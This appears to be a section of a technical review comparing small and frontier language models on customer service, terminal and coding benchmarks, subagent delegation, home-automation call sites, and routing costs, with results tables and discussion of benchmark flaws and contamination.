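Some studies of customer service score only the text of the model's reply. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026) fine-tuned nine small models on 128,335 examples from synthetic conversations with a bank. Each model received a summary of the conversation so far and the customer's latest message, then wrote a reply of up to 128 tokens. The models had no tools, so they could not change an account.

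The researchers measured how closely each reply matched a reference answer. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three people mark replies out of five for sounding human, following the conversation, tone and suitability for the task. The table shows results for three of the small models and all three commercial ones. ROUGE-L measures shared wording.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Claude's mark | People's mark |
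|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.384 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.396 | 3.68 | 4.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.202 | 2.15 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.277 | 3.77 | 4.19 |
| Virtuoso-Large (about 72 billion) | 0.316 | 3.94 | 4.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.304 | 4.15 | 4.63 |

On shared wording, the two better small models beat every commercial model. Both kinds of judge put them below all three.

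ROUGE-L scores a reply by the longest series of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "I have refunded 12 dollars to your card", the reply "I have refunded 21 dollars to your card" shares seven of eight words and scores 0.88, though the amount is wrong. "Your 12 dollars will be back soon" is right but scores 0.27. Such a measure favours models trained on the style of the reference answers. The small models had trained on more than 100,000 answers in that style, while the commercial models had seen none. Cooray and colleagues accept that this mostly explains the small models' lead.

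GPT-4.1 scored low even though it had polished the reference answers itself. It worked from the original agent's replies when polishing, but in the test it had to generate the content itself, and a good reply can differ from the one that agent gave.

The judges also had faults. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of replies, it preferred Qwen3-8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash by 55.8% to 26.6%, with the rest tied, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given the two models almost equal scores. Haiku preferred GPT-4.1 to the small Llama model by 67.0% to 17.9%, a clearer lead than the half-point gap between their scores out of five suggests.

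People rated Llama and GPT-4.1 almost equally at the end of a conversation (4.62 and 4.76), when replies are mostly polite formulas. The gap was wider in the middle (4.10 and 4.63), where the customer's problem is either solved or not. The researchers conclude that the best small models come near the large ones. That may be true of tone, but the small models got their lowest marks for doing what the customer needed. The study also has no scores for the small models before fine-tuning or for a fine-tuned large model, so it can't show how much the training or the size contributed.

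### How closely simulated customers resemble real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench as its test case, concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. τ-bench's makers had already noticed some of the problems. In one conversation, the simulated customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking that it was the kind she had asked for. They argue that real customers are careless too. That is fair, but real customers may not be careless in the same ways or equally often.

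*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually direct comparison between simulated and real customers at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. It uses 1,000 real conversations with each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, and 250 simulated ones per version, generated with the commercial simulator Snowglobe. Simulated customers typically wrote 111 words over six messages, while real customers typically wrote 19 words over three. About a quarter of real customers sent a single message.

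The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini check every conversation for five kinds of failure. They also built a simpler simulator by instructing a language model to play a Nubank customer. The table shows the average failure rate for each version of the agent.

| Version of the agent | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
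| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the other two. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in four. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, so a company that relied on a simulated customer it had written quickly could have rejected its best agent.

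Seven of the bank's experts also tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones. They were right about 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones, although they couldn't see the tool calls. Snowglobe also simulated the results of those calls, so the comparison doesn't test how an agent works with Nubank's actual systems.

All four versions used OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, so the comparison doesn't show whether simulated customers rank small and large models correctly. Wordy simulated customers might make small models look better by supplying details that real customers give only when asked. They also make conversations longer, which could have the opposite effect. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation only to decide which agents to try with real customers, and they followed the same procedure when they later replaced the agent's model with a mid-sized open-weight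 one.

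## Benchmarks of complete coding tasks

Finished software is easier to grade than a customer conversation because a program can run it and check the result. Most published scores come from the SWE-bench family of tests, in which a model changes an existing program, or the Terminal-Bench family, in which it does a job at a computer's command line. Specialised training can raise a small model's score on both, but frontier models are still far ahead, by a margin that depends heavily on the test.

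### What the model has to do

Each SWE-bench problem begins with a real GitHub report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before anyone addressed it, then writes a change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct change. Others pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its change passes every test. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed sound, which became SWE-bench Verified.

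A human engineer could fix most of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour each, according to the research group Epoch AI. SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks from the histories of public and private projects, with 731 tasks in its public part.

Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work, including system administration, security and data science. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (Pi, Lam and colleagues, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). One of the 89 tasks, reproduced in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. There is no partial credit, so the finished file must both be smaller than 150 megabytes and correctly classify at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews.

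Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the faults, such as time limits too short for a valid solution and instructions that didn't match the tests. Scores on the two versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Scores before and after specialised training

Three groups have trained Qwen models for terminal work and also published the same models' scores from before that training. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 13,565 generated tasks. Pi and colleagues, at Nvidia, used supervised fine-tuning on about 490,000 examples. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on 5,723 examples.

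| Specialised model | Original model | Terminal-Bench version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax-2B | Qwen3.5 | 2.1 | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Tmax-4B | Qwen3.5 | 2.1 | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5 | 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Tmax-27B | Qwen3.6 | 2.1 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Qwen3 | 2.0 | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-14B | Qwen3 | 2.0 | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | Qwen3 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 27.4% |
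| Terminal-World-8B | Qwen3 | 2.0 | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| Terminal-World-14B | Qwen3 | 2.0 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Terminal-World-32B | Qwen3 | 2.0 | 4.5% | 31.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best frontier model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, scored 68.5% on version 2.0. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Vals AI's results with 87.6%. Terminal-World-32B closed about 40% of its original gap with Gemini. Tmax-9B, which started from a stronger model, closed about a seventh of its gap with Opus. Tmax-27B did not measurably improve.

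Switching to a newer general model can improve scores more than specialised training does. Ivison and colleagues also trained the older Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Its score on version 2.1 rose from 1.1% to 6.4%, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% in the same harness with no extra training. GPT-4 similarly overtook BloombergGPT, so a company with a specialised model may have to repeat the training on each new open-weight release. The newer releases probably start higher partly because their developers already train them for this kind of work, which would also explain why Tmax-27B gained so little.

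Extra training can still help a newer model, at least at a larger size. *T1* (2026) describes training the mid-sized Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to work in a terminal. Supervised fine-tuning added 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and reinforcement learning added another 14.6.

The quality of the automatic checks clearly affected the results. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect their generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained 9-billion-parameter model's score from 27.3% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 59.8% to 65.6% on TBLite, a set of 100 easier tasks. Training Qwen3.5-9B on a smaller set of tasks that it had generated and repaired itself also brought it to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so most of the gain from training didn't depend on a stronger model.

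Failed attempts were useful training data too. Terminal-World-8B scored 15.7% when Cheng and colleagues trained it on both successes and failures, and 10.1% when they trained it on successes alone. The smaller amount of data explains only part of the drop, since the model scored 12.4% when trained on an equally small set that included failures. The researchers think failed attempts cover harder tasks and contain many correct steps, including recoveries from errors.

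A smaller model can score lower than a frontier model and still cost more per task. In Vals AI's tests, the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.4% at 68 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% at 50 cents. Qwen used about 1.1 million tokens per task, four times as many as Opus. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget general model, scored 79.0% at 5 cents. A company with its own hardware might run Qwen for less than Vals AI paid, but it would have trouble matching Luna on both price and score.

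### A small general model

The best published scores for a small model come from one trained broadly, for coding, office work and general tool use. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), at the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, trained it from scratch and describe it in *Nanbeige4.2-3B*. It has 3 billion parameters, or 4 billion including those that represent individual tokens. The frontier scores below are the highest that OpenAI cites for the two SWE-bench tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's for Terminal-Bench.

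| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.1% | 63.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.8% | 46.9% | 80.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 29.2% | 44.1% | 68.5% |

Nanbeige trails the frontier by 17 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 33 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks are longer.

Nanbeige scored well above Tmax-9B on Terminal-Bench, but under easier conditions. Yang and colleagues allowed Nanbeige four hours per attempt, whereas Ivison and colleagues kept the benchmark's own time limits for Tmax-9B. Both groups also tested Qwen3.5-9B without extra training. It scored 29.2% in Yang's tests and 20.5% in Ivison's, so differences in set-up, including the version of the test, account for about nine points, as much as specialised training added to Tmax-9B. Nanbeige still beat Qwen3.5-9B by 15 points under equal conditions, so it is probably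 stronger than Tmax-9B.

Nanbeige takes more computation to run than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, because it passes each input through its layers twice. This gives it some of the ability of a larger model without extra parameters to store. The second pass takes about as much computation as the first, so the total per token is closer to that of an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters.

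### Repeated attempts

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's harness, leads the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard with 87.4%. Suvarna and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, put the strongest small models at 28.8%. To explain this gap, they asked whether small models are unable to do the tasks they fail or can do them occasionally, and whether the models can detect when they have succeeded.

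The researchers compared Tmax-9B, the original Qwen3.5-9B, and GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. GLM-5.2 scored 67.8% in Vals AI's tests, some way behind the leaders, but its open weights let them run all three models under the same conditions. Each model attempted every task 32 times. The table gives the results on TBLite.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
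|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Success when the model picks from Qwen's attempts | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Share of the possible gain recovered by picking | 28% | 31% | 53% |
| Predicted success minus actual success | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |

Tmax-9B trails GLM-5.2 by 17.7 points with one attempt per task, and by 8.0 points when one success in 32 attempts is enough (pass@32). Many of the small model's failures are therefore on tasks it can sometimes complete. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B scored 61.8% with 32 attempts, about the same as GLM-5.2 with one (62.3%).

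Given 32 attempts at each of the easier tasks, the original Qwen3.5-9B solved as many tasks as Tmax-9B, the specialised version. Specialised training made success on these tasks more frequent but did not increase the number the model could solve. On the harder Terminal-Bench tasks, it raised pass@32, the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts, from 56.2% to 61.8%, or five more tasks out of 89.

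The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. In a separate comparison of harnesses, Suvarna and colleagues report 79.7% for GLM-5.2 on TBLite with the harness they used for the main experiments, against 72.8% in the table above. The higher figure would put Tmax-9B about 25 points behind on a single attempt. Scores also depend on the harness. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1% in a harness designed for small models and 25.0% in the more elaborate OpenHands. GLM-5.2 had its best score and Tmax-9B its worst in Terminus 2, the usual harness for Terminal-Bench.

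The researchers also had GPT-5 sort the failures by type. For all three models, the most common failures were repeating steps that had already failed, disobeying the instructions, and not checking their work thoroughly enough. The small models made these mistakes more often, but they had no distinct weakness that a developer could fix separately.

### Picking the successful attempt

Repeated attempts help only if someone or something can pick out a good one. To test this, Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the logs of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task, without the reasoning behind them. The model scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and the researchers took the one with the highest score. They then calculated

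share recovered = (success of the picks − success of a random pick) ÷ (pass@32 − success of a random pick)

On TBLite, picking at random succeeded 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Qwen's own picks succeeded 54.2% of the time, so it recovered 12.2 of the 43.0 points between random and perfect picking, or 28%. Tmax-9B recovered 31% and GLM-5.2 recovered 53%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen recovered 41%, Tmax-9B 45% and GLM-5.2 65%.

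Training that raised Tmax-9B's success per attempt by 13 points thus barely improved its judgement. The model did even worse when choosing among its own attempts, recovering 23% of the possible gain on TBLite, while GLM-5.2 recovered 72% from the same attempts. If Tmax-9B made 32 attempts and chose one itself, it would succeed about 62% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt by GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 chose instead, Tmax-9B would succeed about 76% of the time. But the logs ran to as many as 48,000 tokens each, so GLM-5.2 might have to read 1.5 million tokens per task, and it would probably be cheaper to have GLM-5.2 do the task itself.

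The models in this experiment could only read the logs. A coding agent can often write tests and run them on the finished program, which might make a small model better at choosing among attempts. A company that already has reliable tests doesn't need a model to choose, so the pass@32 scores become much more relevant. Even then, Luna's 5 cents per task is hard to beat, because 32 attempts cost less than that only if each costs under about 0.16 cents.

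### Deciding when to ask for help

A company might let a small model try everything and pass difficult tasks to a frontier model. The cheapest way to identify the difficult tasks is to have the small model estimate its chance of success before it starts.

Suppose each failure costs $5, and the frontier model succeeds 88% of the time but costs 50 cents more per task than the small model. Handing a task to the frontier model saves money if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points (0.50 ÷ 5), which happens when the small model's chance is below 78%. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 80% on average but succeeded 42% of the time. If it gave that estimate for every task, it would hand over none and fail 58% of them.

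In one of the study's tasks, which involved a web service with access tokens, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 made the same prediction and succeeded 26 times. In another task, Qwen sensibly predicted only an 18% chance of success, and it succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful, so a system that asked for help only after Qwen noticed a failure would almost never have done so.

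Suvarna and colleagues also report a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's predicted chance of success and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40, so both small models would have done better by always predicting 50%. GLM-5.2 would have scored slightly better, at 0.20, by predicting its average success rate for every task. Subtracting a model's usual overconfidence would improve these estimates. A company would probably do better still by measuring how often the small model succeeds at each kind of task and deciding from that.

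### Why benchmark scores can hide a gap

On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's budget model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's then flagship GPT-5 scored 74.9%. This small gap may understate the difference between them, because a test can't separate models well once they all pass most of it. Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, has 74 harder tasks because scores on the old version had bunched together.

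| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |

Luna was 8 points behind Fable 5 on the old version, but on the new one it completed fewer than half as many tasks as Fable 5. GLM-5.2, the large model in Suvarna and colleagues' study, completed 5.1%. A small model would probably complete hardly any. The best models have since improved, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on version 4.0.

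Faulty tests also limit the top scores. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct change under another name would fail. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left frontier models almost no room to show an advantage.

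SWE-bench Pro was supposed to fix this, but frontier models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended the test in February 2026, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that is right, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, which can inflate the scores of weak and strong models alike.

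Models may also have seen the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. The SWE-bench projects and their original fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some fixes from memory, and that GPT-5.2 could do so from a short hint. Contamination can distort a comparison in either direction. A large model can probably remember more fixes, which would exaggerate its lead. But a small model trained on the same projects can score close to a large one and then do much worse on code that neither has seen. Ivison and colleagues found no overlap between their training tasks and Terminal-Bench, but that doesn't rule out exposure during Qwen's original training.

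SWE-bench problems come with a written report and usually need only a modest change. They leave out much of what makes programming hard, such as interpreting a vague request or planning a change across a large system. A frontier model's broader ability should matter more for those tasks.

Fresh tasks are the best protection against contamination, and some companies write private ones, as Cursor does for its CursorBench. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made public ones from terminal sessions that programmers had recorded and shared. (The benchmark has no connection with the Terminal-World models.) They turned 80,870 recordings into 1,530 tasks and checked 200 by hand. Terminal-Bench lacks 91% of the commands these tasks involve. The best of eight frontier models completed 62.5% of the checked tasks, and the models' scores correlated only weakly (0.20) with their scores on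 Terminal-Bench. A weak correlation is unsurprising among models of such similar strength, and it might be much stronger if the comparison included small models.

There is less evidence on how specialised small models handle unfamiliar work, but it is fairly encouraging. Tmax-9B was trained on terminal tasks in one harness, yet it beat the original Qwen3.5-9B by at least 8 points on TBLite in each of three other harnesses. It also scored 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which its training didn't target, compared with 46.2% for the original. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are all in Python and come from well-known public projects, so a company with private code in another language would have to run its own test.

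## Experiments that replace one part of an agent

A company can keep a frontier model for most of an agent's work and give one narrow part to a small model. This is closer to what Belcak and colleagues propose than replacing the whole agent would be. The frontier model may also detect and correct the small model's mistakes. Two experiments in 2026 tested this approach on working agents. One gave a coding agent a small specialised helper, and the other compared models at each point where a home-automation system calls one.

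### A subagent for terminal commands

Coding agents build programs and run their tests, which produces long logs. An agent usually needs only a few lines of a log, but the whole log goes into its input and adds to the cost of every later step.

In *Terminus-4B* (2026), Garg, Nitin and Huang at Microsoft moved the running of builds and tests to a subagent, a secondary agent with its own input. The main agent sends it requests in plain English. The subagent runs the commands, reads the logs and returns a short summary of each result. Its only tool is the terminal, where it runs one command at a time, and the harness makes it answer after ten turns.

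One example is a new feature for Serilog, an open-source C# library. Without the subagent, the main agent ran 18 terminal commands, many of them the same tests with a different filter on the output, and took 40 turns and 2.46 million tokens. With the subagent, it took 32 turns and 740,000 tokens. The subagent ran nine commands and reported that the build had succeeded, that all 769 unit tests had passed, and that one other test had failed because a stored list of the library's public functions was out of date. The main agent received about 200 tokens at a time instead of the full logs.

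The number of turns fell by only a fifth, but the average turn shrank from about 62,000 tokens to 23,000. Most of the saving therefore came from keeping the logs out of the main agent's input. A subagent that runs on a frontier model can do that too, and Microsoft's default used the same frontier model for both agents. Garg and colleagues asked whether a 4-billion-parameter model could do the subagent's job.

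### How Microsoft trained it

Terminus-4B is Qwen3-4B after two stages of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on records of the subagent in real use, when it ran on a frontier model. This taught the small model how to use the terminal and lay out a summary.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 2,700 tasks, with eight attempts at each. To collect the tasks, the researchers ran a frontier agent on problems from GitHub projects. They saved every request it made to its subagent, the state of the project at that moment, and the frontier subagent's attempt. During training, an untrained Qwen3-4B replaced the main agent and only passed on the saved request. Every attempt at a task therefore began from the same point, and the researchers didn't have to pay for a frontier main agent.

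Scoring the attempts was harder, because two different series of commands can both be right, and the right commands can still end in a vague or invented summary. A frontier model condensed each attempt into a short outline and graded it against the saved one. The reward was

r = ½(execution − faults) + ½(summary)

Execution includes choosing the right commands, and faults include missed errors and invented results. The last term measures how accurate and detailed the final summary is. If each score runs from 0 to 100, an attempt with 80 for execution, 10 for faults and 20 for its summary scores 45 overall. With the same commands and a summary score of 90, the total rises to 80. An attempt with no summary in the required format got −100.

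Reinforcement learning failed when Garg and colleagues skipped the first stage, fine-tuning. The average reward stayed at about 20, while the model's behaviour drifted far from its starting point. With the fine-tuned model, the reward started at about 37 and rose above 50, with much less drift. The researchers think the untrained model rarely produced the right behaviour by chance, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. They call fine-tuning essential, although one failed run doesn't rule out success with other settings.

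### What the small subagent saved

The main test used the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main agent.

| Subagent | Change in frontier tokens | Main agent's own terminal commands per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | +0.5% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned only | −13% | 1.1 |
| Terminus-4B | −13% | 1.0 |

The saving of 13%, or about 110,000 tokens per task, is far below the 70% in the Serilog example because the main agent in that example ran 18 terminal commands, nearly five times the average here. The paper's headline figure of up to about 30% comes from Microsoft's own set of 150 C# problems, which require more building and testing.

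Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole saving on SWE-bench Pro, but reinforcement learning made the summaries more useful. The main agent ran a command of its own after 14% of its requests to Terminus-4B, compared with 27% for the untrained model. It did so after 4% of requests to an Opus subagent, so the small model was still less dependable.

SuanNi, in *Can a 4B Small Model Replace Top‑Tier Closed‑Source LLMs?*, reports a success rate of 31.5% with Terminus-4B, close to the 30% that the main agent reached alone. The difference of 11 tasks could easily be due to chance, and the results are also compatible with a true loss of two or three points. The baseline is low by later standards, since *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists models that score between 46.4% and 67.7% on the original version of SWE-bench Pro. A stronger main agent might run fewer unnecessary commands and have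 less to gain from a subagent.

The success rate was also a poor measure of the subagent. In another test on the C# problems, the researchers took away the main agent's terminal, so every command had to go through the subagent. The agents solved between 44% and 48% of the problems whichever model ran the subagent, even an untrained one. The main agent made up for the untrained model's poor answers by asking again, about 1.5 times per task compared with 0.9 for Terminus-4B and for Opus. Frontier token use was 9.5% higher with the untrained subagent than with an Opus one, and about 20% lower with Terminus-4B.

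This arrangement suits a small model because its mistakes usually just use extra tokens, and the frontier model still finishes the task. But when a small model issues refunds, a wrong refund goes through unless something checks the model's calls before the harness carries them out.

The paper reports savings in tokens, not money. Much of what the subagent saves is repeated input, which providers often discount, so the main agent's bill probably falls by a smaller percentage than its token count. The researchers also trained only one size of model, so they don't know whether the main agent would rely more on a larger one.

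### Five call sites in a home

Kasnesis and colleagues compared nine models at the five call sites of Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system. At the first site, a model sorts the user's request into one of four kinds, and at the second, it classifies requests about managing the home's devices and automations. The third turns a command such as "turn off the TV" into an action on a named device. The last two are generative. One plans automations that keep running, and the other writes their Python code.

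The 280 test cases came from a real home and a real office. The local models were general open-weight models with no specialised training, compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. The table gives the percentage correct, rounded to whole numbers, for the four best local models and the two hosted ones.

| Model | Sorting requests | Classifying management requests | Device control | Planning | Writing code |
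|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemma4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Gemma4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 |

Small models did as well as hosted ones at the two classification steps. At device control and planning, only the mid-sized models, Gemma4 12B and 26B, came close to the hosted models. Gemma4 26B, the best all-round local model, is a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters.

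To compare Gemma4 26B with Sonnet 5, the researchers looked only at cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning any such case. Sonnet won all ten at writing code. With equally good models, the chance of a result that lopsided in either direction would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Haiku won eight of nine against Gemma, and the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.039.

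Neither hosted model was significantly better at the other four sites, but the test had little power to detect a difference. Gemma and Sonnet disagreed on only three cases at each classification site, where even a 3–0 result would give p = 0.25. At device control, they differed on five cases, and Sonnet won all of them. At planning, Gemma won seven of the cases where they differed and Sonnet won five, which is the best evidence that the models are about equal.

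Gemma's trouble with code was fairly narrow. It matched the hosted models on five of 12 kinds of programming job, though each kind had only three to seven cases. It fell furthest behind where Wactorz has rules that differ from ordinary Python habits. For example, a function might look as if the program should wait for its result when it must not. The prompt explained these rules with right and wrong examples. Fine-tuning might teach them better, but the study didn't try it.

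### Acting on a device that isn't there

In 39 of the 116 device-control cases, the user named a device that the building didn't have, and the prompt explicitly stated that the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B, a small model, still acted in 34 of them, the 87.2% mentioned earlier. Such a model might switch off a lamp when the user asks it to switch off a television that the house doesn't have.

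Qwen3.5 0.8B made the opposite mistake and returned an empty list of actions for all 116 requests. It scored 33.6% because doing nothing was correct for 39 of them. A bigger model wasn't necessarily safer or more useful. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen acted on two-thirds of the impossible requests, and the 4-billion-parameter one ignored most of the possible ones.

Constrained decoding that permitted only real device names would have let most of the unwanted actions through. Across all the models, 53 of the 70 actions the models took on impossible requests named a real device in the building.

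Specialised training can make a model of about this size dependable at a single decision. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier at Airbnb, with 2 billion effective parameters, that screens text for breaches of the company's policy on transparent pricing. After fine-tuning, it matched frontier models on 10,000 test examples at about 1% of the cost. It answers in under a tenth of a second, and Airbnb's limit is a fifth of a second because the check holds up publication. The classifier outputs a score, so Airbnb can choose how certain it must be before it blocks a listing. Choosing a device from a long list is harder, and home-automation developers would have to collect examples of requests that the model should ignore.

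### The live test

Kasnesis and colleagues also sent 46 requests to the running system under three set-ups. A person checked whether each request had the right effect, whether nothing else changed, and whether the reply was true. The fourth column of the table leaves out three requests that were affected by faults or limits in the software around the models.

| Set-up | Immediate commands | Automations | Total without the three | Hosted cost |
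|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model at all five sites | 25/26 | 15/20 | 39/43 | $2.47 |
| Hosted for planning and code only | 24/26 | 15/20 | 39/43 | $0.70 |
| All local | 24/26 | 12/20 | 35/43 | $0 |

Using the hosted model only for planning and code matched using it for everything, at 28% of the cost. Full hosting leads 40 to 39 if the three excluded requests are counted. With so few cases, the test could miss a gap of several points, and the only judge knew which set-up was running.

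The hosted model made some mistakes that the local ones avoided. A user asked for the lights to come on when the living-room door opened, and the fully hosted system turned on every light in the house. The local models replied that the door had no sensor.

The main drawback of the cheaper set-up may be delay. The two best local models took 10 to 14 seconds to choose a device action on the researchers' machine, compared with about 3 seconds for Sonnet 5, so users would wait longer for a light to come on. Using a simple search to shorten the list of devices in the input might reduce both the hosted bill and the local delay, but the researchers didn't vary the list's length.

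Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, switched one step of its live product to GPT-5.4 nano, a cheap general model. The step infers which code repository a request concerns. The typical call became about 10% faster and much cheaper, but the slowest calls didn't improve. The company advises using the smallest model that reliably does a step, provided the step is narrow and software can validate the answer.

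### Routing requests by difficulty

Routing means sending each request to one of several models. The home-automation system routes by call site, which means its developers decide in advance which model handles each kind of call. This needs no extra model to make the choice, but an unusually hard request goes to the same model as an easy one of the same kind.

Other systems choose a model for each request. Some use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over if the answer isn't good enough. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou described an early example for language models, FrugalGPT, in 2023. Others use a router, which predicts which model a request needs before any model answers. For RouteLLM (2024), Isaac Ong and colleagues trained a router on records of which answers people preferred.

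Preferences between chat answers may not predict which model will make correct tool calls, since a model can write a pleasant reply and still issue the wrong refund. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a router for tool calls that tries to choose the cheapest model likely to get the call right.

Chaos Labs' *Cortex Router · tau2-bench* tests routing by difficulty in simulated customer service. The router assigned each of 100 tasks to one of three OpenAI models. It completed 66 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the three, completed 65 on its own. The router's average cost was 52% lower than Sol's, but one extra success is no evidence of better service. Assigning tasks to the three models at random would also have saved money, so the fairest comparison for a router is random assignment with the same total cost.

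A second version of the router chose among Qwen3.7 Plus, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Chaos Labs found that it completed 81% of tasks at 15.9 cents each, 6 percentage points below Kimi K3 alone and 61% cheaper. This implies that Kimi K3 cost about 41 cents per task. Over 100 tasks, the router would therefore save about $25 but fail about 6 more, so it saves money overall only if each extra failure costs less than about $4.

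Routing can't help much when the models perform almost equally. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared two kinds of routing on its own tests, where accuracy differed by only 8 points between a 30-billion-parameter model and a frontier model. The company warns that tests this easy make it harder to show the value of routing.

### The cost of escalation

In the simplest cascade, every request first goes to the small model, and some then go to the large one. If an attempt costs a_s with the small model and a_l with the large one, and a share e of requests escalates, the average cost is

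C = a_s + e·a_l

If an attempt costs 1 cent with the small model and 20 cents with the large one, and 30% of requests are escalated, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 cents per request. Sending every request straight to the large model costs 20 cents per request. The cascade has the lower model cost as long as fewer than 95% of requests escalate.

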